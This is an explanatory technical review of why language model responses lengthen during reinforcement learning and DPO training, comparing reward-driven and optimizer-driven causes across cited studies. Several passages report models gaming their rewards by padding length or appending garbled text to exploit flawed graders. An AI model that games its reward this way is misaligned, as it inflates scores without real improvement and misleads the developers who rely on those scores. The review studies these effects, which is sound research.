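# Reward-driven and optimizer-driven growth of response length in language model training

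## What are the possible causes of longer responses?

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to produce responses that score well, either on a measure of human preference or on a check of whether the final answer is right. Responses often grow longer during this second phase. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. Its responses lengthened steadily, a trend that DeepSeek described as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length of two other models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, fell during training.

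### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and samples one. Generation stops when the model samples a special stop token or reaches its token limit. Length therefore depends on the same probabilities as the rest of the response. If the stop token had a probability of 1 in 500 at every position, responses would average 500 tokens. Halving that probability would double the average to 1,000.

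The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is a response sampled from the policy during training, and each rollout receives a reward. The reward may come from a learned reward model, which is trained on preference judgments to score responses. It may also be a verifiable reward, which a rule computes, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the expected reward. With this 0-or-1 reward, if one of four responses to a question is correct and the baseline is their mean reward of 0.25, the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the correct response, including its stop token, more likely and the tokens of the wrong responses less likely.

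In symbols, with R for the reward, b for the baseline and π for the policy's probabilities, the gradient of expected reward is

average over prompts and rollouts of (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make a token more likely. The formula sums over tokens because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The formula does not divide by the number of tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so subtracting the same baseline from every response's reward changes the estimate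 by zero on average.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several update steps on each batch of rollouts. The policy changes after the first step, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. To limit how far the policy moves, clipping removes the gradient from a token with a positive advantage once its ratio exceeds, say, 1.2, and from a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below a matching lower limit. The baseline usually comes from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward at every token. Many setups add a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains these components.

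Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline, so it needs no value model. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All tokens in a response share the same advantage.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, without rollouts or a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation. For any reward and any KL penalty of strength β, a formula gives the best policy. Solving it for the reward yields β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the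 same prompt. The remaining term is the implicit reward, and training widens the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the dispreferred response.

### Causes in the reward

The simplest cause is a reward that favors length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader scored each response against a checklist, called a rubric, and responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Across 500 prompts at eight checkpoints, longer responses satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, while items that require something to be absent showed almost no relation to length. The paper reports this only as a correlation. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) gives firmer evidence from an experiment that changed the reward. It reports that responses grew without limit when the reward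 had no length penalty and stayed stable when it had one. Learned reward models can also favor length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) identifies reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward, as a source of explosive growth.

A perfectly accurate reward can also lengthen responses if longer ones succeed more often. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems when it writes 500 tokens and 60% when it writes 1,500, and it writes each length half of the time. The mean reward is 0.45, so long responses have an average advantage of +0.15 and short ones −0.15. The update makes long responses more likely, even though length is not part of the reward.

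*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case of responses growing because the problems require more reasoning. The researchers trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole response. Responses became much shorter on a broad set of science questions with images, but grew when the researchers added a set of mathematics problems. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning these problems require. The comparison is confounded, however, because harder problems produce more wrong answers, and the paper's own analysis implies that a higher share of wrong answers can itself increase length under a loss like GSPO's.

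Growth in response length is reward-driven if following the exact gradient of expected reward would produce it, either because the reward favors length or because longer answers succeed more often. Optimizer-driven growth is the rest, and it comes from the ways the update departs from that gradient. Liu, Yin and colleagues make a similar distinction between reward-driven changes in length and a preference for length "embedded in the loss function". Optimizer-driven growth is the broader category because it also includes the effects of the baseline, the KL penalty and the choice of rollouts. Their clearest evidence for the distinction comes from two runs on the same vision-language model that differed only in the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

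Random rewards make it easy to distinguish optimizer-driven growth from reward-driven growth. If a coin flip decides each reward, every response has the same expected reward and the exact gradient is zero, so any systematic growth must be optimizer-driven. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the expected update is also zero for a loss that averages over tokens, as long as the advantages come from centered random rewards. Unequal weights on long and short responses would then not be enough to produce a steady drift, which would need another explanation, such as clipping or the KL penalty.

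### Causes in the update

The loss can weight long and short responses differently. Lambert gives an example with two responses of 4 and 7 tokens and equal advantages. Under length division, which divides each response's loss by its token count, each token has a gradient of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one. Under token aggregation, which averages over all 11 tokens, every token has a gradient of 0.18, so the longer response carries more weight in total.

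*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training reasoning models of up to a trillion parameters, compared token aggregation with length division on a 104-billion-parameter model. Responses grew markedly longer with token aggregation, while their length stayed flat with length division. This result fits poorly with the common claim that length division makes GRPO-trained models write more, so the direction of the effect evidently depends on the rest of the setup.

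The baseline, clipping and the KL penalty can each add a push of their own. A baseline has no average effect in the exact gradient, but Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that this stops being true under length division. For a response of T tokens, the average update for a prompt becomes

∇(mean of R/T) − b × ∇(mean of 1/T)

The first term favors short successful responses. The second term reduces the mean of 1/T whenever b is positive, which favors longer responses. A higher baseline strengthens this effect.

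The combined update can lower the success rate. Schwab's example has one prompt and three responses: a failure of length 100 with probability 0.1, a success of length 1 with probability 0.1, and a success of length 100 with probability 0.8. Length division gives the short success a hundred times the weight of each other response. The average update takes probability away from the long success, and some of that probability goes to the failure.

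Dividing the advantage by its standard deviation can also lengthen responses. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied this on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The models were at first too weak to earn the reward for a correct answer, so early rewards were either 0 or 0.1. If half of a group of responses earns each reward, subtracting the mean gives advantages of ±0.05, and dividing by the standard deviation raises them to ±1. Responses lengthened faster and stayed longer with this division than without it. The growth came from the negative advantages, since training on them alone reproduced it, while training on positive advantages alone gave results similar to the run without the division.

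Clipping can change the balance between right and wrong answers in training. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the shrinking responses under GSPO partly to clipping limits that removed more wrong responses than right ones, so the pull toward short correct answers dominated. A KL penalty also affects length, because it draws the policy back toward the reference model's probabilities, including the probability of the stop token.

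The last cause is which rollouts reach the update, and in what form. Every training run has a maximum response length. *Ring-Zero* compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the larger limit produced responses nearly twice as long for a marginal gain in reward. A tight limit can shorten responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, some early responses reached the token limit during long, repetitive reasoning, before giving an answer. The study suggests that shorter responses may have helped the models finish.

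A length limit can affect response length through the reward or through the optimizer, depending on how the training code handles unfinished responses. If an unfinished response scores 0, the limit is part of the reward, and the exact gradient already favors responses that fit. If the code instead discards unfinished responses, these long failures never receive the negative advantage that would have pushed the model toward shorter responses. This effect is optimizer-driven, because the rewards of the remaining responses are unchanged.

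### Where DPO fits

The distinction between reward and optimizer effects assumes a reward that exists apart from the policy, which DPO doesn't have. Its implicit reward is a function of the policy's own probabilities, so each update changes the policy and the reward together. DPO also never samples from the policy during training, so there is no average reward over the policy's own responses, and no exact gradient of that average to use as the standard for telling the two effects apart.

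In DPO, even the form of the loss is hard to classify as a reward-driven or optimizer-driven cause of longer responses. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, points out that the gap between two responses of different length therefore partly reflects length instead of quality. The model's developers replaced the sum with a mean over tokens. This change could be described as a fix to the reward or to the loss, because in DPO they are the same expression. Instead of trying to separate the two, one can ask how much growth the preference data would justify, since DPO can lengthen answers even when preferred responses are barely longer than dispreferred ones.

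### Why the distinction matters

*Ring-Zero* shows that responses can keep getting longer even after developers fix a flaw in the reward. With a loose rule for response format, the model appended endless garbled text after its answer, and length rose while the reward stagnated. The developers then gave credit only to responses that ended properly with the stop token, which removed the garbled text. Under token aggregation, however, responses kept getting longer, even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt.

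Extra reasoning can add little on such questions, so the loss is a plausible cause of the longer responses. Another possible cause is that the same weights answer easy and hard questions, so a habit learned on hard ones can carry over. In a later stage, the developers switched to length division to prevent uncontrolled growth. Accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 88.1% to 92.5% during that stage, so continued improvement did not require a loss that promotes length.

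The distinction also affects what we can infer about a model's abilities from the length of its responses. Researchers have often read growing responses as a sign that a model is learning to reason, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the loss may have contributed to the growth, in which case some of the added text may not reflect any new skill. They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced more self-reflection, passages in which a model questions or rechecks its work, than its base model did, but responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

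## How much of the growth can a length-favoring reward explain?

Researchers noticed early that responses grew when they trained models with PPO against a learned reward model, but they largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt to find its source. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, which people compared in pairs. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes in place of pairwise judgments. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both responses and was prompted to make one of them worse.

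PPO raised the mean response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The evaluation stopped responses at about 256 tokens, so the Stack model might have written more without that limit.

### How much of the reward gain came with length

Reward rose along with length in all three cases. To measure how much it rose at equal length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses by length into 20-token bins. They calculated the change in mean reward after PPO within each bin, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to bins with more responses.

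On WebGPT, PPO raised the mean reward by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that gain, about 2%, remained when comparing responses of equal length. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The researchers suggest that Stack differs because its responses were already near the length limit, so making them longer could add less reward.

The method needs bins that contain responses from both before and after training, and on WebGPT and Stack the two sets hardly overlapped. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on runs with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer to where they started. The share of the gain achieved at equal length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

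These percentages divide up the gain in reward, not the growth in length. If some quirk of the optimizer had lengthened the responses, a reward model that favors length would still have scored them higher, and the bins would look the same. The analysis shows that little of PPO's reward gain on WebGPT came from anything other than length, but it can't show what caused the extra tokens.

### A reward that measured only length

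Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when a response has the target length L, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. A panel of language models preferred the length-trained model's responses to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The corresponding figures for PPO with the learned reward model were 58%, 58% and 63%.

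A panel of this kind may favor long answers, so the researchers added a control. They sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the length-trained model's responses, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training on length had evidently changed the content too. The researchers hypothesize that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to gain length by writing more descriptive text.

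The experiment shows that PPO can lengthen responses when the reward favors length. It doesn't reproduce the growth on WebGPT, where responses reached 118 tokens with the length-only reward and 230 with the learned reward model. The two rewards differ in shape, since the length-only formula penalizes responses longer than 156 tokens.

A length-favoring reward leaves another part of the WebGPT growth unexplained, because training limited responses to 156 tokens while the evaluation allowed 256. The mean of 230 tokens in the evaluation is therefore well above any length that was rewarded in training. PPO could train the policy not to stop within the first 156 tokens, but the policy's behavior after that point was a side effect of this training. Something similar may have happened on RLCD, where a length-only run without a KL penalty averaged 163 tokens, far above its target of 120.

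### Changing PPO and changing the reward model

The researchers then tried to stop the growth, first by changing PPO. One variant rescaled the reward by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Another added a length penalty. A third replaced responses above a length threshold with randomly chosen responses from the same batch before the update. A fourth tripled the strength of the KL penalty.

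They also changed the reward model's training data without changing PPO. To balance the data, they grouped preference pairs by difference in length and dropped pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost. To augment it, they added pairs in which a response to the given prompt is preferred to a response to a different one. In the last variant, they kept about half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had been least confident.

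The table gives mean response lengths in tokens. A dash means there is no usable result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rescaled reward | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 |
| Long responses removed | 127 | – | – |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
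| Balanced preference data | – | 148 | 82 |
| Augmented preference data | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 | 244 | 97 |

Every successful change to PPO still left responses longer than at the start, and each earned less reward than standard PPO. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward model was the main source of the growth. The remaining growth is weak evidence for this, because an optimizer effect that these changes didn't address would also have lengthened responses.

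The rescaled run suggests that the optimizer plays a large role. Rescaling changes how large the reward is relative to the KL penalty but hardly changes which of two responses scores higher. Yet on WebGPT it cut the growth from 130 tokens to 28. The reward model may explain why responses grew longer, but how much they grew depended on the strength of the update.

The balanced run on Stack is much better evidence that the reward drives growth. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. Standard PPO had lengthened responses, but the same algorithm with this different reward model shortened them from 203 tokens to 148. The panel preferred these responses to those of standard PPO 57% of the time.

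The same test was inconclusive elsewhere. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, and responses still grew. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model matched only 52.6% of held-out judgments, barely better than chance. The dataset with the most growth therefore has no run that used a working reward model unaffected by length.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness, which slightly favored short responses, with a correlation of about −0.3. PPO with this reward didn't lengthen responses. This is unsurprising because refusals are short and usually harmless, but it shows that PPO in this setup didn't lengthen responses under every reward.

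### Does a correlation with length predict growth?

A reward that correlates with length could drive growth. Whether it did is a separate question, and the correlation can mislead in several ways.

A correlation between length and reward can make the policy write more only if it holds among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores, but the baseline removes differences between prompts, so these differences don't train the policy to write more. A correlation computed over all prompts at once mixes them with the differences between responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing eight responses to each prompt.

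Even so, their correlations predicted the amount of growth poorly. On RLCD, augmenting the data reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but responses grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 under standard PPO. On WebGPT, augmentation cut the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35, while training on low-confidence pairs left it at 0.67. The two runs ended at nearly the same length, 139 and 141 tokens.

The correlation between reward and length measures how consistently reward rises with length, but the policy responds to how much it rises. Even a tiny bonus for length gives a correlation of 1 if it is perfectly consistent. The correlation also describes only the responses it was measured on, and training moves the policy toward different responses, for which the relation may differ.

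### How a small bias in the data becomes large growth

The preference data favored longer responses only mildly. The longer response won 55.7% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet WebGPT, which had the smallest imbalance, had the strongest correlation between length and reward and the largest growth in response length.

Part of the amplification happens while the reward model learns. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the difference was large, the longer response usually had the higher score, even when people had rejected it. Length was an easy pattern to learn from noisy judgments, so a small set of easy examples could shape the scores of all responses.

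Optimization then amplifies the bias again. Even if people favor the longer response only 56% of the time, a reward model can turn that noisy tendency into a fixed bonus for each extra token, and the policy can then earn more reward on every prompt by writing a longer response.

Suppose, for illustration, that response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, and that each extra token adds 0.002 to the reward model's score. A response 30 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one then scores 0.06 higher. Under a standard reward model, a response that scores d points higher wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so the longer response wins 51.5% of the time, an imbalance that would be hard to notice in the data.

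With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For normally distributed lengths, this moves the mean by

bonus per token × variance of length / β = 0.002 × 900 / 0.04 = 45 tokens

Responses become 45% longer. The value of 0.04 for β is the one that Singhal and colleagues used in their standard runs.

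Developers soon began to correct the data for length bias. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model for the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM on 221,866 comparisons. They sorted pairs into buckets by difference in length and balanced each bucket so that the longer response won half the time, as Singhal and colleagues had done. They note that narrower buckets remove more of the bias, but they could not eliminate it from the rewards entirely. Even with balanced data, the reward model may still pick up features that go along with length, such as lists or extra examples.

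### Varying the reward while keeping the algorithm

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied step by step how much a reward depended on response length. They began with a critic (PPO's value model) that had learned to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct. They froze it and used its score at the end of each response as the only reward to further train a 4-billion-parameter policy. The setup excluded two possible optimizer-driven causes of length growth. It had no KL penalty, and it made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect.

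The critic's score favored short responses, averaging 0.88 for the shortest tenth and 0.13 for those that reached the limit of 5,120 tokens. Much of this decline was justified, since accuracy fell from 92% to 14% over the same range. But the score also fell with length when correctness stayed the same. Among correct responses it dropped from 0.92 to 0.61 even before the limit, and among wrong ones from 0.37 to 0.17. The critic had probably learned to treat length itself as a sign of failure, because long responses usually failed in the rollouts it was trained on.

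To remove this bias, the researchers estimated the curve of score against length among responses with the same outcome, and subtracted that curve from the score. The full correction lowered the scores of the shortest responses by 0.108 and raised those of the longest by 0.129. One run used no correction, two applied the curve up to a certain length and held it constant beyond that, and one applied the whole curve. The researchers measured the strength of each correction by how much it varied within a group of eight responses, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and wrong responses.

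| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in length | Best accuracy on AIME 2026 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Length followed the reward closely and even changed direction with it. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the runs lasted for different numbers of steps and each figure compares the last step with the first. The largest increase was also close to the maximum possible, since 97% of responses reached the token limit by the end of that run.

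Response length did not change over 300 steps in a comparison run with ordinary PPO, which rewarded correct answers and kept training its critic. The rest of the algorithm was the same, so those shared parts evidently didn't force growth by themselves. However, the starting policy had already gone through 700 steps of PPO, and its response length may have settled before the comparison began.

A perfect correction should have left length roughly unchanged, apart from any real advantage of longer or shorter answers. Li and colleagues attribute the 33.6% growth to dependence on length that remained in the reward. After they corrected a related reward, longer responses still scored lower among correct responses, but now scored higher among wrong ones. Correcting for the average effect of length can therefore remove the overall trend while still rewarding wrong answers for being longer.

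The run with the most growth also reached the highest accuracy, 29.2%, compared with 25.0% for the best ordinary PPO run. Li and colleagues don't attribute the gain to length. Each change in the correction altered both response length and which responses the reward favored, so no comparison isolates the effect of length. Longer responses were also less often correct in the critic's training data.

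The accuracy gain also disappeared while responses stayed long. Between the first step and step 250, the number of times a response stated its answer rose from 1.8 to 68, and the share of responses that never finished their reasoning rose from 25% to 91%. The repetition of answers tracked the loss of accuracy more closely than length did.

Another run kept the fully corrected reward but replaced PPO's baseline with group-relative advantages, as in GRPO. Length rose by almost the same amount, 33.4%, but this comparison is not very informative because both runs ended at the token limit. Length grew faster in the group-relative run, where more than 90% of responses reached the limit from step 150 onward, compared with step 231 under PPO. The researchers point out that dividing by the group's standard deviation increases the correction's share of the advantage.

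### Adding a reward and adding a penalty

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* used GRPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model with three different rewards to answer questions about sound recordings. The first reward checked the answer and its format. The second added a score for the reasoning, based on a checklist that a stronger model kept revising to target the policy's current weaknesses. The third also subtracted a fixed amount for every token of reasoning.

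The researchers expected the checklist to lengthen responses, since a longer response has more chances to satisfy an item. Responses grew without limit when there was no length penalty, which fits this expectation. But the penalty would limit growth from any cause, so its success doesn't identify the cause. Comparing the first two rewards is more informative because they differ only in the checklist. The study contrasts the unlimited growth with a "degenerate collapse" in length, which suggests that responses didn't grow when only the answer and format counted.

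Much of the extra text under the second reward seems to have been unnecessary. Accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, was 75.2% with the first reward, 77.2% with the checklist, and 78.0% with the checklist and the penalty. A heavier penalty lowered accuracy to 77.2%, which the researchers attribute to overly compressed reasoning.

### The same preferences under different algorithms

Response length depends on more than the learned preferences. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a preference model that compares responses along three dimensions instead of giving a single score. Their method, GPRL, resembles GRPO but rescales each dimension separately before adding them up, so that a dimension doesn't dominate just because its numbers are larger. It also shifts weight away from any dimension that begins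 to dominate during training.

GPRL's responses were 15% shorter than those from GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size. Both the reward and the algorithm differed, so this comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference. Other runs kept the preference model and changed only the algorithm. SPPO and GPO, which train in rounds on batches of comparisons, produced responses about 1.5 and 2 times as long as GPRL's. Within GPRL, rescaling all dimensions together instead of separately made responses about 32% longer.

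Rescaling also changes how much each dimension counts, so one could describe that last change as a new reward. With the ordinary single-score reward model, the algorithm mattered far less, and the lengths under GRPO, SPPO and GPO were within about 4% of one another.

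## Why does DPO lengthen answers when its preference data barely favor length?

Like PPO, DPO lengthens answers. On the three datasets from the previous section, Singhal and colleagues found that DPO raised the mean length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO lengthened responses more on all three, but the source of the growth is harder to identify with DPO because it has no separate reward model to examine.

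### How DPO turns preferences into a loss

DPO starts from the same goal as PPO with a KL penalty of strength β. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive its loss from the best policy for that goal. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r, this policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

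r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The loss for a pair is the negative log of the probability that the preferred response w wins against the rejected response l. By the formula in the previous section, that probability is σ(m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and m is the difference in reward. The term β log Z(x) cancels, leaving the margin

m = β log [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)]

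The margin m is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of β × σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin grows. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 at first and every pair has a weight of β/2.

### How much answers grew

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) published the first detailed study of length under DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human judgments. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations of length, which were about 74 tokens for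 the dialogues and 14 for the summaries.

After DPO, answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than typical responses in the training data. The researchers tried β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values led to longer answers.

Most of the growth in length came early. In a run on the dialogue data with β = 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate, based on GPT-4's comparisons of the model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset, peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Other developers had noticed that DPO seems to stop improving after a few hundred steps. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learns to write more, which GPT-4 tends to favor, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

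### A loss with a length term

To counter the growth, Park and colleagues subtracted α times the number of tokens from the reward in DPO's starting goal. The best policy then depends on r − α|y|, where |y| is the length of the response. Solving for r gives the same expression as before plus α|y|, so the margin in the loss becomes

m + α(|w| − |l|)

When the preferred response is longer, the new term is positive and increases the margin m. A larger margin means a smaller weight, σ(−m), so the policy learns less from the pair. With α = 0.01 and a preferred response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the weight starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, it starts at 0.73. The policy only has to learn the part of each preference that the length term doesn't account for.

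With this loss, answers grew only slightly. Win rates rose a little on the dialogues and fell a little on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit is clearer when comparing runs with answers of similar length. Standard DPO can keep answers short if β is large, but regularized runs with a smaller β matched that length and improved the win rate by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries.

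Over two epochs on the dialogue data, the regularized model's win rate improved steadily and ended above standard DPO's. Its answers were almost half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Since GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, this is good evidence that much of the text standard DPO added was of little use.

### Does the implicit reward explain the growth?

Park and colleagues attribute the growth to the implicit reward's behavior on answers unlike the training data. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers the trained policy wrote. They conclude that a DPO policy can exploit its implicit reward's errors on unfamiliar answers, just as a PPO policy can exploit the errors of a learned reward model. They argue that any exploitation must come from the implicit reward because a DPO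 policy is the best policy for that reward.

This argument is circular. The implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so every policy is the best one for its own implicit reward, however it came about. If a bug in the training code had doubled answer length, the implicit reward would favor length too.

The correlation on the policy's own answers is also weak evidence, because it can appear without any change in length. The policy tends to sample tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. Each token therefore adds a little to the implicit reward on average, so longer answers accumulate more of it.

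Suppose the reference model chooses between two words with equal probability at every position, while the policy chooses them with probabilities of 75% and 25%. Both models are equally likely to stop at any point. On the policy's own answers, the log ratio averages

0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5 = 0.13 per token

If the policy's answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, length explains about 65% of the variance in implicit reward, even though training has not changed length. On answers from the reference model, the implicit reward averages −0.14 per token, so longer answers would score lower. A correlation between length and implicit reward that appears only on the policy's own answers therefore does not prove a bias toward length.

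Length explained a similar share of the variance for Park and colleagues' regularized models, even though those models' answers were hardly longer than before DPO. This confirms that the measure is a poor guide to growth in answer length.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a follow-up study, gives the diagnosis some support. It compared Pythia models of three sizes and found that the implicit reward depended on length more strongly in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones, and more strongly when the policy stayed closer to the reference model. If word choice alone caused the correlation, staying closer to the reference model should weaken it, because the average log ratio per token shrinks faster than its random variation and length then explains less of the variance. This suggests that part of the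 correlation reflects a real change in length. The study's hypothesis is that a policy relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference model.

A better test would compare the implicit reward with an independent standard. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with explicit reward models on preference data that differed from the training data. Across five such settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower than that of the explicit models by 3% on average and 7% at most.

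But Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found the reverse on answers from a DPO-trained model. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. This suggests that the implicit reward is not always less reliable on the policy's own answers, although GPT-4o may also favor longer answers.

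### Can a four-token gap double the length?

A small average difference in length between preferred and rejected responses may explain much of the growth. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyzed DPO for a simplified policy that assigns a weight to each feature of a response, such as its length. DPO counts all pairs equally at the start of training, so the first update depends only on the average difference in features between preferred and rejected responses. If preferred responses are longer on average, the policy begins to favor length immediately.

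They also derived an approximate formula for the weights at the end of training. If length is the only feature, it becomes

weight per token = 2 × average gap / (β × average squared gap)

This formula allows a rough estimate of how much growth the data would justify. Let s² be the variance of length among responses to the same prompt. The difference between two independent responses has a variance of 2s², so the weight is about the average gap divided by βs². The policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^(weight × length), which raises the mean length by about weight × s². The variance cancels out, leaving

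growth in mean length ≈ average gap / β

With β = 0.1, the gap of 3.9 tokens that Park and colleagues found in the dialogue data implies growth of 39 tokens, and the gap of 2.7 tokens in the summaries implies 27. The many very long responses in the dialogue data increase the effect. If lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 78 tokens, which roughly matches the dialogue data, the same weight doubles the mean to 156. A small preference for length can therefore justify large growth when the KL penalty is weak.

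Such a preference would be very hard to detect on the training pairs. In the dialogue example, a response that is 78 tokens longer has an implicit reward only 0.05 higher. If implicit rewards vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5, length explains about 1% of their variance. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation on these pairs, which is compatible with a preference strong enough to double the length.

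In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of amplification with bold section headings instead of length. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which the preferred response always had three sections and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 sections per response to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of sections left the average almost unchanged at 6.1, and reversing the preferences reduced it to 1.1. Ordinary supervised training on the three-section responses lowered it to 4.4, closer to the number in the examples.

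DPO learned from the pairs to write more sections, and ended up writing far more than the pairs contained. The experiment's data were more extreme than ordinary preference data because the response with more sections always won. With no exceptions, putting more weight on the number of sections always reduces the loss, so the weight keeps growing until training ends.

### Where the simple explanation fails

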